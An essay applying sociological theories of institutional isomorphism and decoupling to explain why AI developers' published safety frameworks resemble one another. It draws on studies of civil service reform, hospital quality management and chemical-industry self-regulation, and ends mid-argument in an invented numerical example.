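# Institutional isomorphism and the spread of AI safety frameworks

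## The theory of institutional isomorphism and the documents it is asked to explain

In the sociology of organizations, institutional isomorphism is the process by which organizations in the same field come to resemble each other for reasons other than efficiency. A government may pressure them, they may copy each other, or their staff may have had the same training and know the same people. Sociologists developed the idea with schools, hospitals and large corporations in mind. Since 2023, AI companies have seemed to fit it very well.

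In September 2023 Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with the declared aim of making AI safe, published a policy on how it would test its models for severe dangers and what it would do if it found them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own in December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did so in May 2024. There is little to explain in these three cases, because the companies compete for the same researchers and people worried about catastrophic risk from AI helped to found or staff all of them. But by early 2025 Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, had published such a document too, as had Amazon, the South Korean search company Naver, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. These companies have different founders, sell different things and answer to different governments. Yet their documents share, to varying degrees, the same parts: a short list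 of catastrophic dangers, some indication of when a model becomes dangerous, tests to determine whether it has, and corresponding safeguards.

### One commitment from start to finish

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. Companies use different names for it. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of them center on an if-then commitment. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will have certain protections in place before going further.

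Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons. Companies word the commitment differently, but they usually start by describing the threat as a chain of events. In this case, someone without specialist training wants to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen and gets the know-how from a chatbot, which answers questions and suggests a way round each failed step. The company then works out what abilities a model would need to make the difference in that chain. This level of dangerous ability is the capability threshold, and a model that reaches it requires stronger safeguards. For biological weapons, the threshold might be that the model gives a person with a basic scientific education substantially more help towards a working weapon than textbooks and search engines do.

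Nobody can test that directly, so the company's staff use indirect tests. They ask the model about laboratory procedures and compare its answers with those of specialists. They also ask biologists to probe it. They may give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, and see which group draws up the better plan. A careful company runs these tests on a version of the model that no longer refuses dangerous requests, because a thief or a clever user might also get past the refusals. It also treats results somewhat below the threshold as a warning, since a model's abilities can grow between rounds of tests.

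If the results stay below the alarm threshold, the company releases the model with its ordinary protections. If they do not, or if the staff cannot rule the ability out, the company must apply the safeguards it named in advance: filters that block the relevant questions and answers, monitoring of suspicious accounts, and tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run without the filters). Until those safeguards are in place, the company does not release the model and, in stricter versions, stops training it.

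Every step leaves room for judgment, such as how much help counts as "substantially more" and who decides that a test result is low enough. Two companies could agree on the whole structure and still disagree on everything that determines whether a given model goes on sale. An explanation of why the frameworks look alike therefore has to specify which similarity it explains, since the reasons companies share a structure may be unrelated to the reasons they share a number or a phrase.

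### DiMaggio and Powell on why organizations grow alike

The standard theory of such similarity comes from DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). The iron cage is the sociologist Max Weber's image for modern bureaucracy, which he thought competition had forced on firms and states. DiMaggio and Powell agreed that organizations were still becoming more bureaucratic and more similar, but argued that the cause had moved "from the competitive marketplace to the state and the professions".

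DiMaggio and Powell's unit of analysis is the organizational field, the set of producers, suppliers, customers, regulators and rivals that together make up a recognized area of activity. A field is wider than a market because it includes regulators. In AI it would include developers, chip makers, cloud companies that rent out computing power, and the government institutes and nonprofits that test models. A field forms gradually as organizations deal with each other more often, a hierarchy and some coalitions emerge, more information circulates, and the participants come to see themselves as engaged in a common enterprise. DiMaggio and Powell argued that, paradoxically, once a field has formed, managers who try to change their organizations for good reasons make them more alike, because they all look to the same regulators, leading rivals and experts.

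Market competition can also make organizations alike, because the less fit ones fail and the survivors resemble each other. DiMaggio and Powell called this competitive isomorphism. But organizations also compete for political influence and legitimacy, and there the usefulness of a practice matters less. The first organizations to adopt an innovation commonly want to perform better. Once it has spread far enough, adopting it mainly makes an organization look proper, and latecomers adopt it because its absence would look bad. DiMaggio and Powell claimed only that a practice can spread without evidence that it works, not that widespread practices are useless. Safety frameworks lack such evidence because they guard against catastrophes that have not happened, so no company can show that its framework has made them less frequent.

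Institutional isomorphism, in their account, works through three mechanisms.

*Coercive isomorphism* occurs when organizations become alike because of formal or informal pressure from governments, partners or others they depend on. DiMaggio and Powell give the example of a manufacturer that installs pollution controls to comply with environmental regulations. They also count persuasion, invitations to join in, and the general expectations of the surrounding society. A minister's request to an AI company would qualify, and the Seoul commitments of May 2024 arguably would too. In those commitments, sixteen companies, later twenty, promised to publish safety frameworks.

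*Mimetic isomorphism* occurs when organizations that are unsure what works become alike by copying others they think are successful or legitimate. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Japan's government sent officials abroad to study the courts, army and police of France, the navy and postal system of Britain, and banking and art education in the United States. The organization being copied may not know about it or want it. The copying can also be unintentional, because consultants and employees who change jobs carry practices from one organization to another.

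In *normative isomorphism*, organizations grow alike because their staff and advisers share training, networks and professional standards. Universities teach future managers and experts what counts as good practice, professional networks keep them in touch afterwards, and employers hire from the same narrow pool. As a result, people in different companies see a problem the same way even before anyone puts pressure on them. DiMaggio and Powell cited earlier research that found little variation among the board members of the largest American corporations.

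### The hypotheses, applied to AI developers

DiMaggio and Powell drew a dozen hypotheses from these mechanisms, and those on dependence, uncertainty and credentials bear most on the AI case.

DiMaggio and Powell proposed that the more an organization depends on another, the more it will come to resemble it, especially when the resources it needs come from few suppliers. They also expected faster convergence in fields whose members deal heavily with the state. The first prediction fits the largest AI developers awkwardly. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rents it computing power, so Anthropic depends more on Amazon than Amazon does on Anthropic. Yet Anthropic published its framework first, and Amazon followed about a year and a half later. If dependence led Amazon to publish, it was dependence on someone else, most likely governments.

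The hypothesis about uncertainty is that organizations model themselves on those they perceive as successful when they cannot tell which means lead to which ends, or when their goals are ambiguous. The fewer models they have to copy, the faster this should happen. This closely fits an AI company writing its first safety framework in 2024. Nobody knew whether capability thresholds prevent disasters, or where to set them, and the company had only a handful of published examples. But every developer faced the same uncertainty. It may explain why those that wrote a framework borrowed from others, but it cannot explain why some wrote one and others did not, or why several published theirs in February 2025 and not a year earlier.

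The hypotheses about professions predict that an organization will come to resemble its field more closely the more it relies on academic credentials to choose managers and staff, and the more its managers take part in trade and professional associations. AI companies hire many people with doctorates, but a doctorate in machine learning does not train anyone to write a safety policy, and specialists in catastrophic risk from AI have no licence or required degree. They resemble a profession much more in their networks than in their credentials, so if normative isomorphism is at work here, it probably operates through meetings, friendships and job changes.

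DiMaggio and Powell warned that their three types are analytic and that real cases often mix them. For instance, an outside body may require an organization to perform a task and specify which profession must perform it, which combines coercive pressure with professional content. A government that asked AI companies for safety frameworks and referred them to a nonprofit evaluator's template would be doing the same. DiMaggio and Powell still thought the distinction was worth keeping because the mechanisms tend to arise under different conditions and may lead to different results. Later researchers have tried to measure the three separately, with uneven success.

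In the original theory, practices spread first and organizations may become alike as a result, so the word "isomorphism" explains nothing by itself. Boxenbaum observes in *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling* that many empirical researchers reversed this order and treated isomorphism as the cause of the spread. Beckert (2010) argues that the same mechanisms can also drive institutions apart. That seems right at least for coercion, since two governments with opposite demands would pull their companies in opposite directions. Similarities or differences among the frameworks therefore neither confirm nor refute the theory, and the evidence has to come from how the documents spread.

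### Policies as a source of legitimacy

Six years before DiMaggio and Powell, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked a more basic question in *Institutionalized Organizations*, which was why organizations have so many departments, programs and written policies. The accepted answer was that this formal structure, made up of offices and positions and the goals and policies that link them, coordinates complicated work. Meyer and Rowan replied that researchers kept finding organizations that broke their own rules, failed to carry out decisions and ran evaluations too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure often fails to coordinate the work, coordination cannot be the whole reason organizations have it.

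Meyer and Rowan argued that the missing reason is legitimacy. People share ideas about what a proper organization has, and an organization without the expected parts looks negligent or irrational. They called these shared ideas myths, though a myth in their sense can be true. It is a rule that presents a social purpose as a technical matter, specifies the proper means to it, and is so well established that no single organization can choose to disregard it.

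One of their examples is close to AI safety. Once safety has become a public concern with laws and professions attached to it, organizations need formal safety rules, departments and programs. No Smoking signs protect a company against charges of negligence and, in the extreme, against the state's closing the building, whether or not anyone enforces them. Another example is the econometric forecast. Perhaps nobody reads, understands or believes it, but it reassures investors and customers beforehand, and if the plan fails, the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. A safety framework with test results attached could serve an AI developer as reassurance before a release and as a defence after an accident.

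The need for legitimacy also gives a company a motive to use other people's words. Meyer and Rowan regarded the evolution of organizational language as one of the most important aspects of isomorphism. An organization with a unique structure has no ready account of itself that outsiders will accept, so it is more exposed to criticism than one whose vocabulary they already know. Borrowing also takes little effort once the building blocks of a proper organization are in plain view. Anthropic had few safety frameworks to work from in 2023, while a company that started in 2025 could download several.

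Meyer and Rowan noted that powerful organizations also try to build their own procedures into the rules that everyone must follow. Car makers, for example, try to shape public opinion about what a desirable car is and the legal standards for a satisfactory one, and their rivals then have to compete under those rules. An AI developer that published a safety framework early and urged governments to expect the same of others would be in a similar position. Pressure that began with a competitor might then look coercive to a late adopter.

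### Decoupling

Adopting a policy for legitimacy creates a practical problem, because general rules often fit particular work badly and close inspection would put the misfit on record. Meyer and Rowan described a solution they called decoupling, in which an organization adopts a formal policy but its actual work goes on largely unaffected. Managers delegate the work to professionals without looking too closely, state goals loosely, and keep inspection and evaluation ceremonial. In one of their examples, hospitals undertake to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting agencies, boards and government bodies help by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, because that makes for steadier relations than inspection would.

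Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. They argued that committed staff work hard backstage to get the work done, and that acting in good faith may be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts when their rules and tasks conflict. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall. They concluded that organizations in an industry tend to have similar formal structures but may differ greatly in what they do. If that holds for AI, a close match between two companies' frameworks is poor evidence that the companies treat a dangerous model in the same way.

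Meyer and Rowan arranged organizations along a continuum that suggests how much decoupling to expect. At one end are those whose output is easy to judge, so customers keep them efficient. At the other are schools, research units and government offices, whose output is hard to judge and whose survival depends more on conforming to accepted rules. An AI developer seems to belong at both ends. A customer can tell in an afternoon whether a model writes good software, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether it would help a terrorist culture a virus. Meyer and Rowan's reasoning therefore implies that a developer would run its product development tightly and its safety policy loosely, though this is a deduction from the theory and companies may well behave differently.

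It is harder to tell whether a company is following an if-then commitment than whether people are obeying a No Smoking sign. Until a model comes near a threshold, a company that intends to keep its commitment looks much the same from outside as one that has forgotten it. Only testing could reveal the difference, and companies do most of the testing themselves.

### Two rival explanations

The frameworks may also look alike because they are sensible. In functional convergence, organizations grow alike because they face the same problem and independently reach the same solution. Meyer and Rowan discussed a related explanation, that organizations come to match their surroundings because they have to manage the same technical and commercial demands. They thought it at least partly consistent with their own.

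There is a fairly strong case that developers could arrive at similar safety frameworks independently. If a developer believes that one of its future models may be dangerous but does not know which, waiting for proof could be reckless and stopping now would be ruinous. The obvious middle course is a conditional plan, which needs a trigger, a way of detecting it and a response. A competent engineer could quickly work out that structure without knowing about Anthropic.

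The need to manage AI risk does not by itself explain why the companies single out the same few dangers, divide ability into similar levels, or allow themselves similar exceptions. Evidence against functional convergence, the view that the frameworks are similar because the companies faced the same problem, has to come from features like these, which the problem leaves open. In the same way, an odd mistake shared by two exam papers is better evidence of copying than a shared right answer. Even this evidence will seldom settle the question. The later adopters could all read the earlier frameworks online, so strict independence is hard to believe, and a company may copy a rival's plan precisely because its own staff have checked it and found it sound.

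The other rival explanation is a common source, an earlier document or group that several adopters drew on, so that they resemble each other without copying each other. The Seoul commitments could be one. They list what a safety framework should contain, and two signatories that each worked through the list would end up with similar headings even if neither had read the other's framework. Tracing who influenced whom requires telling this apart from imitation. If Amazon's framework resembles Microsoft's because Amazon's staff studied it, then Microsoft influenced Amazon, but if both companies followed the same list, the influence came from whoever wrote the list.

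A common source explains where a framework's content came from, but not why the company published it, which is what coercion is best at explaining. The two can easily have different explanations in the same company. A developer might publish because a minister asked, but take its headings from an international pledge, its thresholds from a rival and its tests from a nonprofit. Calling that case coercive would accurately describe the decision to publish but nearly none of the text.

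### Weakly tied developers

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, evaluators, funders and institutes organized around reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Some of its members proposed safety frameworks before most companies had one, so they plausibly caused the frameworks to spread. Anthropic is a poor test of this explanation because its founders already shared the community's worries. They might well have written a framework even if no government had asked for one and there had been no rival to copy, so Anthropic's case is consistent with almost any explanation.

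A weakly tied developer is one with few founders, staff, funders or advisers from that community. When such a company publishes a safety framework, it is an informative case because strong ties to the community cannot explain the decision. The explanation must be pressure, imitation, the company's own reasoning, or professional ties much weaker than Anthropic's.

Ties to the AI safety community vary in strength, and a company may have one kind without another. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had written about the dangers of machine intelligence before he started the company, but most of Google has no such history. Amazon has few roots in the community but has invested heavily in a company full of its members. Counting ties can also mislead, because one adviser who drafts the policy may matter more than a hundred employees who never see it.

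Ties can also follow from adoption. A company that signs a pledge under pressure and then hires safety researchers to write the promised framework will look well connected a year later, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the researchers brought the framework with them. A study that explains adoption by ties therefore has to measure the ties as they stood before the company decided. Even then, the measurement will miss some influence, because the officials who asked for the pledge may have taken advice from the same community. A developer with no ties could publish a framework whose main ideas came from people nobody at the company has met.

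## What studies of other industries show about telling the mechanisms apart

Sociologists who study cities, hospitals and corporations seldom know what managers were thinking when they adopted a practice. They usually have to infer the motive from which organizations adopted it, a few facts about each one, the order in which they adopted it, the form it took, and its effect on the work. AI safety frameworks pose the same problem with far fewer cases. One study of hospital management covered more than 2,700 hospitals, whereas the Seoul commitments have twenty signatories. The statistical methods will not work on so small a group, but much of the reasoning behind the research designs still applies.

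### Civil service reform in American cities

The best-known design comes from Tolbert and Zucker's *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), which follows the spread of civil service rules among American cities between 1880 and 1935. Under the older patronage system, the party that won an election gave city jobs to its supporters. Civil service rules required cities to hire on merit, usually by examination, and kept employees from being fired when the other party won.

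Civil service rules spread quickly in states that required their cities to adopt them, and gradually in states that left the choice to each city. In the states that left it to cities, characteristics such as a city's size and share of immigrants predicted whether it would adopt the rules in the early years, but not later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities had adopted civil service to solve their own problems, while the later ones did so because it had become part of what a proper city government looked like.

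The inference is based on the expectation that organizations will adopt a practice if they have the problem it solves, and not otherwise, whatever the year. When signs of the problem stop predicting adoption, something else is probably driving it. The later cities may have copied their neighbors, listened to professional reformers, or expected their state to impose the rules soon. Comparing states isolates the effect of a legal requirement fairly well, but it is much less useful for separating imitation from professional norms among the cities that were free to choose.

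The researchers may also have measured the wrong characteristics. *Civil Service Adoption in America*, a more recent study of the same reform, notes that earlier work considered reformers, demographics, political institutions and party competition but left out the influence of city employees. Civil service gave employees new protections, so they had an obvious reason to push for it. If they grew better organized over time, some late adoptions that look like deference to a social norm may have resulted from ordinary interest-group politics. Studies of this kind can easily mistake the effect of an unmeasured influence for the effect of legitimacy.

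The same reform includes a clear case of a common source. According to *Diffusion of Civil Service Reform*, a study of the federal and state governments, American reform leaders took the basic principles and wording of the Pendleton Act of 1883, which set up the federal merit system, from the people who wrote Britain's civil service reform. The American reformers cared mainly about patronage in states and cities, but they succeeded first in Washington, and that success gave them legitimacy and leverage elsewhere. After the Social Security Act of 1935, most federal programs that states and localities helped administer made funding conditional on minimal merit principles in the personnel systems they paid for.

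Suppose a state adopted a merit system around 1940 to keep its federal funds. A researcher who looked only at the date would call the adoption coercive, while one who traced the system's principles would find that they came from reformers in London. Both would be right, because the funding requirement explains why the state adopted a merit system and the reformers' ideas explain what the system contained.

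Late or forced adoption can also have real effects. *Bureaucracy, Infrastructure, and Economic Growth*, an economic study of American cities in the early twentieth century, found that adopting civil service increased the share of city spending that went to roads and sewers, after controlling for differences between cities and between years. Its hypothesis was that professional bureaucrats would be more willing to wait for the benefits of such projects, which take a long time to appear. Because the result is an average, some cities may have changed nothing, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the whole reform was ceremonial.

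### Early and late versions of the same practice

Tolbert and Zucker's analysis looked at whether a city had civil service rules, but two cities with rules might have had very different ones. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization or Conformity?*, examined the form a practice took after adoption. They studied total quality management, an approach borrowed from manufacturing in which staff measure errors and delays, trace their causes and change the procedures responsible. For a sample of over 2,700 American hospitals, they combined a survey of how hospitals had implemented the approach with archival data on efficiency and legitimacy.

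Early adopters tailored the practices to their own circumstances and gained efficiency, while later adopters took up the standard version and gained legitimacy. Westphal and colleagues also found that the effect of belonging to a network of hospitals depended on these institutional factors. A hospital that learns from its peers before a standard version exists can choose what suits it, but later it may learn from them mainly what everyone else is doing. Researchers therefore cannot assume in advance what effect ties between organizations will have.

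Data on outcomes made the conclusion much stronger than the wording of the programs could have alone. If late adopters resembled each other because the standard version was the best one and the pioneers had already made the mistakes, they should have become more efficient too. Nobody can run this check on AI safety frameworks, because there is no measure of catastrophes avoided. If the late frameworks turn out to be more alike than the early ones, that would fit either conformity or companies learning from their predecessors.

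Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, returned to quality management in hospitals and questioned the claim that early adopters want results while late adopters want approval. They argued that economic and social considerations interact, and that both early and late adopters respond to how they frame the decision, for instance as an opportunity or a threat. A hospital can want fewer infections and a better reputation at the same time. If so, the date of adoption is weak evidence of motive. A developer that published its framework in the week of a summit might have been responding both to a government and to its own staff's worries about a model.

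### Plans that companies announced and did not use

To find out whether companies adopt a policy for show, a researcher has to record adoption and use separately. Westphal and Zajac (1994) did this in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, which covers 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades. These plans tie part of an executive's pay to the company's results over several years, so that the executive gains when the shareholders do. Many of the companies adopted a plan and then made little or no use of it.

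Westphal and Zajac found that unused plans were especially common in companies with powerful chief executives and in companies that had performed poorly. A powerful chief executive can more easily resist having pay put at risk, and a company with bad results has the most to explain to its shareholders. Delay or muddle could explain some unused plans, but there is no particular reason to expect more of either in these two groups. As with the hospitals, early adopters were more likely to be pursuing the plan's stated purpose, and later ones may have been seeking legitimacy.

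In a follow-up study, *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), Westphal and Zajac analyzed over 400 corporations across ten years and concluded that adopting a pay plan can produce significant positive reactions from stockholders even if the company never implements it. Symbolic adoption could also deter more substantive reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. An unused policy can therefore do harm by taking the place of one that would have worked. Similarly, a published AI safety framework might reduce the pressure on a legislature to act. The stock market results make this possibility worth investigating, but investors judging a pay plan are very different from legislators judging a technology.

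### Responsible Care

The closest parallel to the safety frameworks is Responsible Care, a program of environmental and safety codes that the American chemical industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created in 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes its origins. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the share with an unfavorable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Polls suggested that the public, apart from people living within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company could do little to improve its reputation by itself.

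Such origins seem typical. Nash finds that the environmental codes of American trade associations emerged in industries that citizens and government considered untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control. A researcher who compares industries with and without codes is therefore also comparing distrusted industries with trusted ones.

The association had about 180 member companies, which produced most of the industry's output, and it made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The program had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but not results. One of them, for instance, required an ongoing reduction of waste without specifying how much. A company could set its own target, choose how to meet it and assess its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's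 board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required no outside verification and had not expelled any company for falling short.

King and Lenox set out two opposing predictions about the program. Some scholars expected it to change behavior even without penalties, by each of the routes DiMaggio and Powell had described. Meetings of chief executives could embarrass companies that lagged behind. The codes could change what managers regarded as their responsibility, for example by extending it beyond the factory to the whole life of a product. Members could also learn from each other which methods worked. Many economists instead expected opportunism: bad performers would join to disguise themselves, and companies would adopt the codes on paper while avoiding the cost of following them.

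The economists' prediction implies that a common code removes information by making every company look the same. Without the code, companies would respond to public pressure in slightly different ways, and outsiders could use the differences to identify the bad ones. King and Lenox called this effect a smoke screen. They also compared it to insurance, because after an accident a company could point to its membership as proof that it had followed accepted practice. The code hides bad companies only as long as outsiders find it hard to measure how members perform.

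King and Lenox could measure environmental improvement in the chemical industry because American factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government. They compared members of the industry's self-regulation program with other chemical companies and found no sign that joining had sped up improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. They concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

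Companies were not randomly assigned to the program, so part of the difference may come from the kind of company that belonged to the association. Comparing rates of improvement rather than levels of pollution reduces this problem but does not remove it. The comparison group was still essential. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported that Lenox thought the whole industry was becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. A researcher who followed only the members would have seen their pollution fall and might well have credited the program.

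The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modernized management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. That may well be true, but the study covered an earlier version of Responsible Care. The industry also conceded something to the critics by adding outside verification, one of the things the original program lacked. King's summary of the research, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists the features of programs that work: pressure from nongovernmental organizations or a threat of regulation, and a clear and impartial evaluation of whether members comply.

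### Vague laws and the people who interpret them

Coercion is easiest to recognize when a government orders something specific and organizations do it. Edelman's studies of civil rights law in American workplaces concern the more common situation, in which the order is general. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Edelman examined personnel practices in 52 organizations using event-history analysis, which estimates how likely an organization that has not yet adopted a practice is to adopt it in a given period. The civil rights mandates of the 1960s set off a spread of formal grievance procedures for nonunion employees, even though the mandates only prohibited discrimination and did not require general grievance procedures. Edelman argued that the mandates made arbitrary management in general look illegitimate, and that employers responded to that wider expectation.

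Edelman developed the point in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which drew on a national survey of organizations. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains, the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define it, so organizations had to work out what the term meant and how to measure their own compliance. Laws of this kind also tend to regulate procedures more than results and to be weakly enforced. Employers responded with visible structures such as written anti-discrimination rules and special offices, and the personnel managers and lawyers who designed them largely determined what obeying the law meant in practice.

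The usual ways of measuring the mechanisms work poorly in cases like this. A widely used textbook scheme from Scott and Davis matches each mechanism to things a researcher can observe: rules and laws for coercive pressure, certification for normative, and common beliefs for mimetic. A researcher who found a civil rights law and classified the case as coercive would be right about why employers acted when they did, but would miss that the profession decided what they did. A government that asks AI developers for capability thresholds without setting any also leaves others to decide the content, and those people may influence the result more than the officials who asked.

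### Three kinds of imitation, and a criticism

Copying also takes several forms. Haunschild and Miner's *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (1997) examined how companies chose an investment bank to advise them on an acquisition. A company might pick the bank that most others had used recently (frequency imitation), the bank that companies with certain features, such as large or successful ones, had used (trait imitation), or the bank whose earlier deals had turned out well (outcome imitation). Haunschild and Miner tested all three on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993 and found that each had its own effect.

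Outcome imitation depended on highly salient results. A good outcome here generally meant a low premium, which is the amount a buyer pays above the target's market price. According to Stanford University's account of the research, companies more often chose banks associated with low premiums but sometimes chose banks associated with high ones, which Haunschild attributed to those banks being well known. Uncertainty made companies more inclined to do what most others did, but it strengthened only some forms of the other two kinds of imitation.

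If AI developers behave like firms in other industries, they are unlikely to copy a safety framework because of its results, which are almost impossible to observe. They could still copy what most frameworks contain, or what the most admired developers wrote. The difference would show in features that only one framework has. A late adopter that copies the most common features should leave out one found only in Anthropic's policy, while one that copies Anthropic for its reputation might well include it.

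Few studies define imitation this carefully. In *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge*, Mizruchi and Fein (1999) reviewed how researchers had used DiMaggio and Powell's theory and found that they emphasized the mimetic mechanism more than DiMaggio and Powell had. Of 26 articles that tried to measure and test the mechanisms, only two did so for all three. The rest often attributed a pattern to imitation without ruling out coercion or professional norms.

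A typical study counts how many organizations have already adopted a practice and finds that the higher the count, the more likely the next one is to adopt. Researchers can easily take this pattern as evidence of copying when there was none. Suppose a minister telephones ten companies that have no contact with each other, one after another over ten months, and each adopts a safety policy because the minister asks for one. The number of adopters would rise with each call and another adoption would follow, so the data would look just like contagion. The same would happen if members of one professional network took jobs at the ten companies in turn and each introduced the policy.

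DiMaggio and Powell allowed for mixed cases, and later researchers have generally agreed that the types are hard to separate because they overlap and occur together. That is a fair defense of the theory, but it does not help a researcher who claims to have found imitation in particular. The best way to support such a claim is a better study design, such as comparing states that required civil service rules with states that did not.

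A related bias affects what researchers choose to study. Beckert notes that the literature has focused more on how organizations become alike than on how they diverge. Few studies focus on practices that failed to spread or on organizations that rejected successful ones. But a developer that received the same request as its rivals, could read the same documents and still published nothing provides some of the best available evidence of how much influence the request and the documents could have.

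### What each explanation predicts

The table applies these lessons to AI safety frameworks. It gives predictions, deduced from the theory and the studies above, for the three mechanisms and the two rival explanations, functional convergence and common source. Italics mark predictions that another explanation shares, which therefore can't help tell those explanations apart.

| Explanation | Wording | Dates | Staff and advisers | Conduct | Once the pressure or model document is gone |
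|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Follows the headings of the request or law and adds little. *Same as common source if the request includes a list.* | Bunched after a request or before a deadline, among the companies it reached. *Same as common source if the list and the deadline arrive together.* | Lawyers and government-relations staff lead. Earlier ties to the AI safety community make no difference. *On ties, same as mimetic, functional and common source.* | Companies do what the requesting body can check, and perhaps no more. *Same as mimetic where nobody can check.* | Companies drop the framework, thin it out or stop updating it. |
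| Mimetic | Repeats phrases and oddities from an admired rival, or features that most frameworks share. *Same as common source if all of these also appear in an earlier template.* | Soon after prominent rivals publish, and faster as adopters multiply. *Same as coercive if officials approach companies one by one, and as normative if staff move between them.* | Earlier ties make no difference. *Same as coercive, functional and common source.* | Late adopters have the standard text and uneven practice. *Same as coercive.* | Companies follow the leader's revisions, including those that weaken the framework. |
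| Normative | Shares terms and reasoning, including some that no public document contains. *For public terms, same as common source.* | After hires and meetings, with the best-connected companies first. *Same as functional if those companies also have the most capable models.* | Ties that existed before the decision predict both adoption and content. | Staff follow the framework even where no outsider can check. *Same as functional.* | The framework lasts while the people stay. *Same as functional until they leave.* |
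| Functional convergence | Has the same broad structure in different words, with details that suit the company's products. *On structure alone, same as all the others.* | When the company's own models approach a dangerous ability. *Same as normative if the best-connected companies get there first.* | Engineers who know the models lead. Earlier ties make no difference. *On ties, same as coercive, mimetic and common source.* | The company follows the framework as long as it believes in the danger. *Same as normative.* | The framework lasts until the company changes its mind about the danger. *Same as normative while the staff stay.* |
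| Common source | Matches the source, and adopters share little with each other that the source lacks. *Same as coercive if a government wrote the source.* | Never before the source exists. *Same as coercive if the source came with a deadline.* | Knowing the source's authors helps but is unnecessary. *On ties, same as coercive, mimetic and functional.* | No prediction. | The text stays, and later versions drift apart. |

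An observation helps distinguish between explanations to the extent that it is more likely under one than under the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers whose models differ greatly in ability publish safety frameworks within the same fortnight. If this would happen 80% of the time under coercion with a deadline and 5% of the time under independent reasoning, the timing favors coercion by 16 to 1. Suppose the five documents also have the same broad structure. If that would happen 90% of the time under either explanation, the ratio is 1 to 1, and the resemblance doesn't help distinguish between them, however striking it is.

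Wording is the best evidence for telling imitation apart from a common source, provided that the researcher has the source and can exclude the phrases that came from it. If Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks shared a phrase that was absent from the Seoul commitments, that would point to copying or to another source that nobody has found yet, whereas a shared phrase that also appeared in the commitments would be of little help. Dates are better for telling government pressure apart from a company's own reasoning, because there is no reason to expect the dates of summits to coincide with those of one developer's model tests.

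Only the normative explanation predicts that earlier ties through staff and advisers influence a company's adoption of a safety framework. In principle, evidence of such ties could therefore distinguish it unusually clearly from the other explanations. But companies seldom disclose when they decided to publish or who drafted the text, so researchers can rarely tell whether the ties came first.

A developer's conduct is also weak evidence for telling the explanations apart. A developer that follows its framework when nobody is watching might do so because its staff share professional norms or because it worked out the danger for itself, and outsiders can rarely see whether it does. King and Lenox had a public record of toxic emissions, but there is no comparable record of how strictly an AI company applies its own thresholds.

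The contrasts are sharpest in the last column, but a researcher can observe them only after a government loses interest or a leading developer retreats, and a framework may then survive for reasons unrelated to its original cause. Tolbert and Zucker, and others after them, found that cities rarely abolished civil service rules, including those a state had forced on them. A written policy comes to have staff who administer it and critics who would notice its removal. So if a framework disappears soon after the pressure ends, that is strong evidence of coercion, but its survival is only weak evidence against coercion.

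A single company can also fit several rows, since the date, outline and thresholds of its framework may each have a different cause. Assigning the whole company to one row would wrongly dismiss the evidence that fits the others.

### An invented example of indirect influence

The AI safety community can work through any of the mechanisms, so identifying the mechanism does not show how much the community influenced the result. Comparing developers that have strong ties to the community with those that have weak ties can badly misestimate its influence, as an example with invented numbers shows.

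Suppose ten developers have strong ties to the community and ten have weak ties. Eight of the strongly tied developers (80%) and five of the weakly tied ones (50%) publish a safety framework. An observer who uses the weakly tied group as the baseline assumes the community had no effect on it, and so concludes that the community raised adoption among the strongly tied developers by 30 percentage points.

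Now suppose that without the community, two of the ten developers in each group would have published a framework, or 20%. The community then raised adoption by 60 points among the tied developers and by 30 points among the weakly tied, which accounts for nine of the thirteen frameworks, six in the first group and three in the second. The comparison attributes only three to the community because the baseline group was also affected, so it measures only the difference between the two effects (60 − 30 = 30 points).

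The three additional frameworks in the weakly tied group could have come about in different ways. One developer might have copied a tied rival, another might have answered a minister whose advisers belonged to the community, and the third might have worked from a checklist that members of the community had helped write. A researcher using the table would correctly label these cases mimetic, coercive and common source, but the labels would not show that the community was behind all three. To discover that, the researcher has to ask where the rival and the minister got the idea and who helped write the checklist. Similarly, a state that gave in to federal funding conditions on civil service reform was adopting principles that had come from reformers in Britain.

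The bias is largest when the community is most successful. If its advice led governments to require frameworks, all twenty developers would have one and the gap between the groups would be zero, even though the effect in each group would be 80 points.

The comparison can also err in the other direction, because some tied developers might have written a framework anyway. The same observed figures, 80% and 50%, are compatible with very different effects, depending on what would have happened otherwise:

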